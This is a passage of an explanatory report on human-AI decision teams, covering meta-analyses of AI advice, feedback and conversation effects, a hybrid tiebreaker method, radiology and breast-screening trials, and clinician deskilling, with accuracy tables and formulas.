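| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 |
| People better than the AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks isn't significantly different from zero, but it differs significantly from the loss on decisions. Whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

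The largest contrast in the table is between experiments in which people were better than the AI and those in which they were worse. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with a study that tested different tasks using the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. When classifying photos of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

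Some of the contrast would appear even if everyone judged advice equally well. Suppose all operators accept advice at the same average rates as in the example of 100 cases. If the operator is 80% accurate and the model 70%, the team-accuracy equation gives 80%, level with the better party. Swap the two accuracies and it gives 75%, about 5 points below the better party. People who mostly keep their own answers end up near their own accuracy, which looks bad only when the model is better. Stubbornness can't explain the birds, though. If errors were independent, only the AI was right on about 14% of those photos, and people must have accepted about two-thirds of that advice to reach 90%, even if they rejected every wrong suggestion. (Some of them had also read descriptions of how accurate the AI was on that type of photo.)

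Results don't seem to have improved with newer models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022–23, which might have been the start of a trend. But later evidence suggests otherwise. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents search for, read and analyse experiments with generative AI. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only the 54 experiments that measured the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

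The 2026 analysis excluded simple predictive models, so its results apply more to chatbots than to the classifiers that mark scans. It also includes work such as writing. The analysis found that people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the work, which bears on how to organise advice. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking arrangement is an example. It beat the AI alone by letting the AI decide the easier sentences. But Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

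Medical AI can improve clinicians' performance, but clinicians with AI rarely outperform both clinicians alone and the AI alone, according to a review of 52 studies whose abstract is reproduced in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. Juniors gained more than seniors, and clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output from the start than when they first made a judgment without it. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians caught 66% of cancers without AI and 79% with it. They correctly cleared 82% of healthy patients without AI and 87% with it, but the overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model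 alone.

### Feedback and conversation

The average may be poor because most experiments give people no chance to learn when the AI tends to be wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Only 10 of the papers included a group of participants who were told the right answers.

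| | No feedback (g) | Feedback (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 |

These figures again compare the person and AI together with whichever does better alone. The evidence that feedback matters is strongest where the AI explained its answers, perhaps because people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. However, the 0.30 figure comes from only 24 results, and the true value could be zero. None of the studies randomly assigned who got feedback, so tasks that allow feedback may just be easier to do well with AI.

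People and a model may also do better together than either does alone when they can have a conversation. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to a language model. Alone, people were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right 71% of the time. People working with GPT-4o did better than both. Working with Llama-3.1-8B, which was right only 39% of the time alone, still raised people's accuracy by about 16 percentage points, and they improved even on questions it could not answer by itself.

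Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw the AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't reply. People with advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. They got only 21–38% of the gain available to someone who always knew whether to trust themselves or the AI. On average they still did better than both people alone and the AI alone, but for the law questions that result did not generalise beyond the questions used.

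Conversation plausibly helps, because a person who can ask questions can get a useful formula from a model whose own answer would have been wrong. But the two datasets differ in tasks, people and models as well as in whether people could reply, so isolating the effect of conversation would require an experiment that varied only that. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who do best alone aren't always the ones who do best with AI. People whose messages showed more attention to what information the model had or needed did better with it, but no better alone.

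### A tiebreaker instead of advice

Berger and colleagues collected their acceptance rates, which appear throughout this report, to test an alternative to advice that they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and a model judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the model's answer, decides between them. This is a form of aggregation in which at least one person supports every final answer.

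The ten datasets contain over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases, including skin lesions, growths seen in colonoscopies, deepfake videos, news headlines, hotel reviews and criminal defendants. The researchers tested the method on answers people had already given without AI, rather than running it live. They formed every possible pair of people for each case and calculated how often the method would have been right.

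The method with a human tiebreaker was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (4.45 on average). It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with advice that came with explanations. It did worse in three, all on hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time and a human tiebreaker was little better than chance.

People who received advice and disagreed with it adopted it 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Tiebreakers sided with the model 71% of the time when it was right, and with the first person 47% of the time when the model was wrong. The tiebreaker method was 10 points more accurate than advice when the model was right and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the models were right 77% of the time. At those rates, advice would be more accurate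 if the model were right less than about 53% of the time.

Tiebreakers often sided with the model's mistakes because people tend to misclassify the same cases that a model does. They sided with the model 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. Treating these as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of 0.48, only slightly better than the 0.43 for people who received advice. Response bias differed far more. Tiebreakers leaned towards the model's answer (−0.31), while people who received advice leaned against it (0.63). Berger and colleagues attribute the weakness of advice to both poor discrimination and too little reliance on it. These figures suggest that the tiebreaker method mainly fixes the reliance, by giving more weight to a fairly accurate model.

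### What the extra labour buys

For the example of 100 cases, Berger and colleagues' formula for the tiebreaker method is

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)pH + (1 − pH)pAI·pH

The terms 0.56, 0.098 and 0.168 add up to 0.826, so the method gets about 83 of 100 cases right if all errors are independent. With the rates at which tiebreakers actually sided with the model, the total is about 80, the same as the model gets alone.

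An obvious objection is that the method takes extra work. It needed a second person on 20–49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and would need one on 38 of the 100 here. The advised operator in the original comparison also had no second person to help. A fairer test might show the operator the advice and call in a second person, who hasn't seen it, only when the operator still disagrees with the model. The table compares the options, assuming that operators accept advice at the average rates and that the second person does equally well on the disagreements that remain after advice.

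| Arrangement | Human judgments | Right if errors are independent | Right at observed tiebreaker rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Advice to one operator | 100 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Tiebreaker method | 138 | 82.6 | 79.6 |
| Advice, then a second person | 127 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Majority of up to three people, no model | 242 | 78.4 | – |

On these assumptions, advising the operator and then sending disagreements to a second person is slightly more accurate than the tiebreaker method and needs fewer judgments. Much of the tiebreaker method's advantage over ordinary advice may therefore come from adding a second person rather than from keeping the first one independent. This would need testing, because a tiebreaker could do worse on disagreements where the operator has already considered and rejected the advice.

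The extra work of a second person is easier to justify when that person is good at the task. In five of the datasets, the tiebreaker method beat advice by 17 points when the first person was a poor performer and the second a good one. It did worse than advice when the second person was a poor performer, whatever the first one's skill. A hospital could have junior doctors read every case and senior doctors settle the disagreements. Whether that is worth the senior doctors' time depends on how much harm an error does. Preventing a missed cancer, for example, can justify many second opinions.

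Independence has other advantages not shown in the table. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that adding one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the group's accuracy, because people and models made systematically different errors. A language model may stop making different errors once it has seen the operator's opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models 61 difficult medical cases with and without a clinician's reasoning. Even though the models were told to do their own analysis, seeing an expert's list of possible diagnoses raised the share of replies that included at least three of them from 66% to 94%. When the list left out the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average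 than they did without the clinician's input, and GPT-4o included it 30 points less often. A doctor who shares a mistaken view with a model may therefore get the same mistake back in what looks like an independent second opinion.

### Radiologists who underused accurate predictions

Professionals also miss much of the benefit of a good model. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance, but the predictions did not on average.

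*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, who said that the AI outperformed 78% of the 227 radiologists on one standard measure of accuracy and 90% on another. Assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, but uncertain predictions made radiologists perform worse, and the gains and losses evidently cancelled out.

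Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen. A radiologist may become too confident when the AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow on the X-ray, much as the Danish physicians counted a dipstick result twice. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but could make the second worse.

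The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. An August 2026 version of the paper (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two mistakes. Rajpurkar's proposal keeps a small role for advice. The AI reads the cases it is confident about, and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure.

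### Breast screening mixes advice with triage

Large trials of breast screening have had better results, but advice is only part of what they tested. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. It also showed radiologists the risk scores and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and required 44% fewer readings.

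The labour saving came from triage, since the AI decided how many people would read each image. Radiologists may have detected more cancers because of the AI's marks and scores, because they took more care over images they knew to be risky, or both, and the trial can't separate these explanations. It shows that screening with AI can beat two unaided radiologists, but it had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether radiologists with AI also beat the AI alone.

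Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a German programme in which the two functions are easier to tell apart. The software labelled some mammograms as normal before a radiologist read them. It also had a "safety net", which raised an alert if a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious. This advice, given after the radiologist's first answer, led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Among 463,094 women, radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 for those who did not. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one, although the researchers adjusted for some of the differences.

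### Whether operators lose their skill

Advice from a model could work well at first but fail later if people forget how to judge cases themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, looked for this at four centres in Poland that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. They studied 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from the three months before the centres introduced it with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

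If the doctors had become worse at looking, the harm would be serious, because they would now miss adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they used to find one. But the study was observational, and something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The results of colonoscopies done with AI after its introduction support this explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. Lost skill could explain this drop only if the AI failed to make up for the loss, whereas a change in patients or workload would lower the detection rate both with and without AI.

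Another possibility is that the doctors paid less attention without losing any ability. Someone used to a machine that highlights growths may search less actively on days when it is off. Retraining would not fix that, but regular unaided work might. Attention should recover soon after the doctors go back to working alone, while a lost skill should take longer to return, but three months of data aren't enough to tell which happened.

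Losing a skill matters if an operator still has to catch the machine's mistakes or take over when it fails, but not if the machine replaces the skill completely and nobody will need it again. An operator can also pick up the machine's errors, which is worse than losing a skill. In the tissue-sample experiments, people went on making an AI's error after the AI was gone.

AI doesn't have to erode skill. Berger and colleagues cite early evidence from education that students can come to rely too heavily on AI, but that people seem to benefit when they use it intermittently or first try to find a solution themselves. The tiebreaker method has operators judge every case without help, which should keep them in practice, but nobody has yet tested whether it does.

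### When the model is far ahead

The case for advice changes as models improve and operators don't. In the table, the model's accuracy rises while the operator's stays at 70%. Their errors are independent, and the advised operator accepts advice at the average rates.

| Model alone | Advised operator | Tiebreaker method | Cases only the operator gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 75.4 | 82.6 | 14 |
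| 90 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 7 |
| 95 | 79.0 | 88.9 | 3.5 |
| 99 | 80.0 | 90.6 | 0.7 |

Better models still help the advised operator, but the gap between the operator and the model grows from 5 points to 19. People would probably accept more advice from a model they knew was right 99% of the time. Accepting all of it would close the gap, but the operator would then add nothing to accuracy. The last column shows the most anyone could add by overruling the model, however well they judged its advice. Xu and colleagues encountered this limit on their mixed set of questions, where people were right and the model wrong only 8.9% of the time.

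The tiebreaker method runs into the same difficulty. With independent errors, it beats the model alone only if

pAI / (1 − pAI) < [pH / (1 − pH)]²

For an operator who is right 70% of the time, the right-hand side is about 5.4, so the method stops being worthwhile when the model's accuracy passes roughly 84%. A more accurate model also requires the operator to be better at telling right advice from wrong just to match the model's accuracy. To beat a model that is 80% accurate, the operator must be more than 1.7 times as likely to reject wrong advice as to reject right advice. With a model that is 95% accurate, the ratio must exceed eight, because only the model is right in 28.5 of every 100 cases and only the operator in 3.5.

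*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. The form of help can make a difference. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who used a version of GPT customised for collaboration scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians without AI if they consulted it first, and 6.8 points higher if they used it as a second opinion. A gain of 10 points would still have left the physicians in the 2024 trial below the model's score.

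An operator who has information the model lacks can still help. Suppose a model that reads scans is right on 95 of 100 cases, and 3 of its 5 errors happen because it lacks a fact the operator has, such as the patient's recent surgery. An operator who overrules the model only in those 3 cases gets 98 right, even if they are far worse than the model at reading scans. The call workers in Allegheny County had this kind of advantage. It disappears once the model is given the missing information, which developers can often do.

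Accountability is a reason to keep a person involved however accurate the model is. Vaccaro and colleagues add that full automation may be unsuitable where an AI system's aims don't match human values. In both cases, the operator must be able to recognise a bad decision. If the model is right 99% of the time, an operator who handles 20 cases a day sees a wrong answer only about once a week, and so gets little practice at recognising one.
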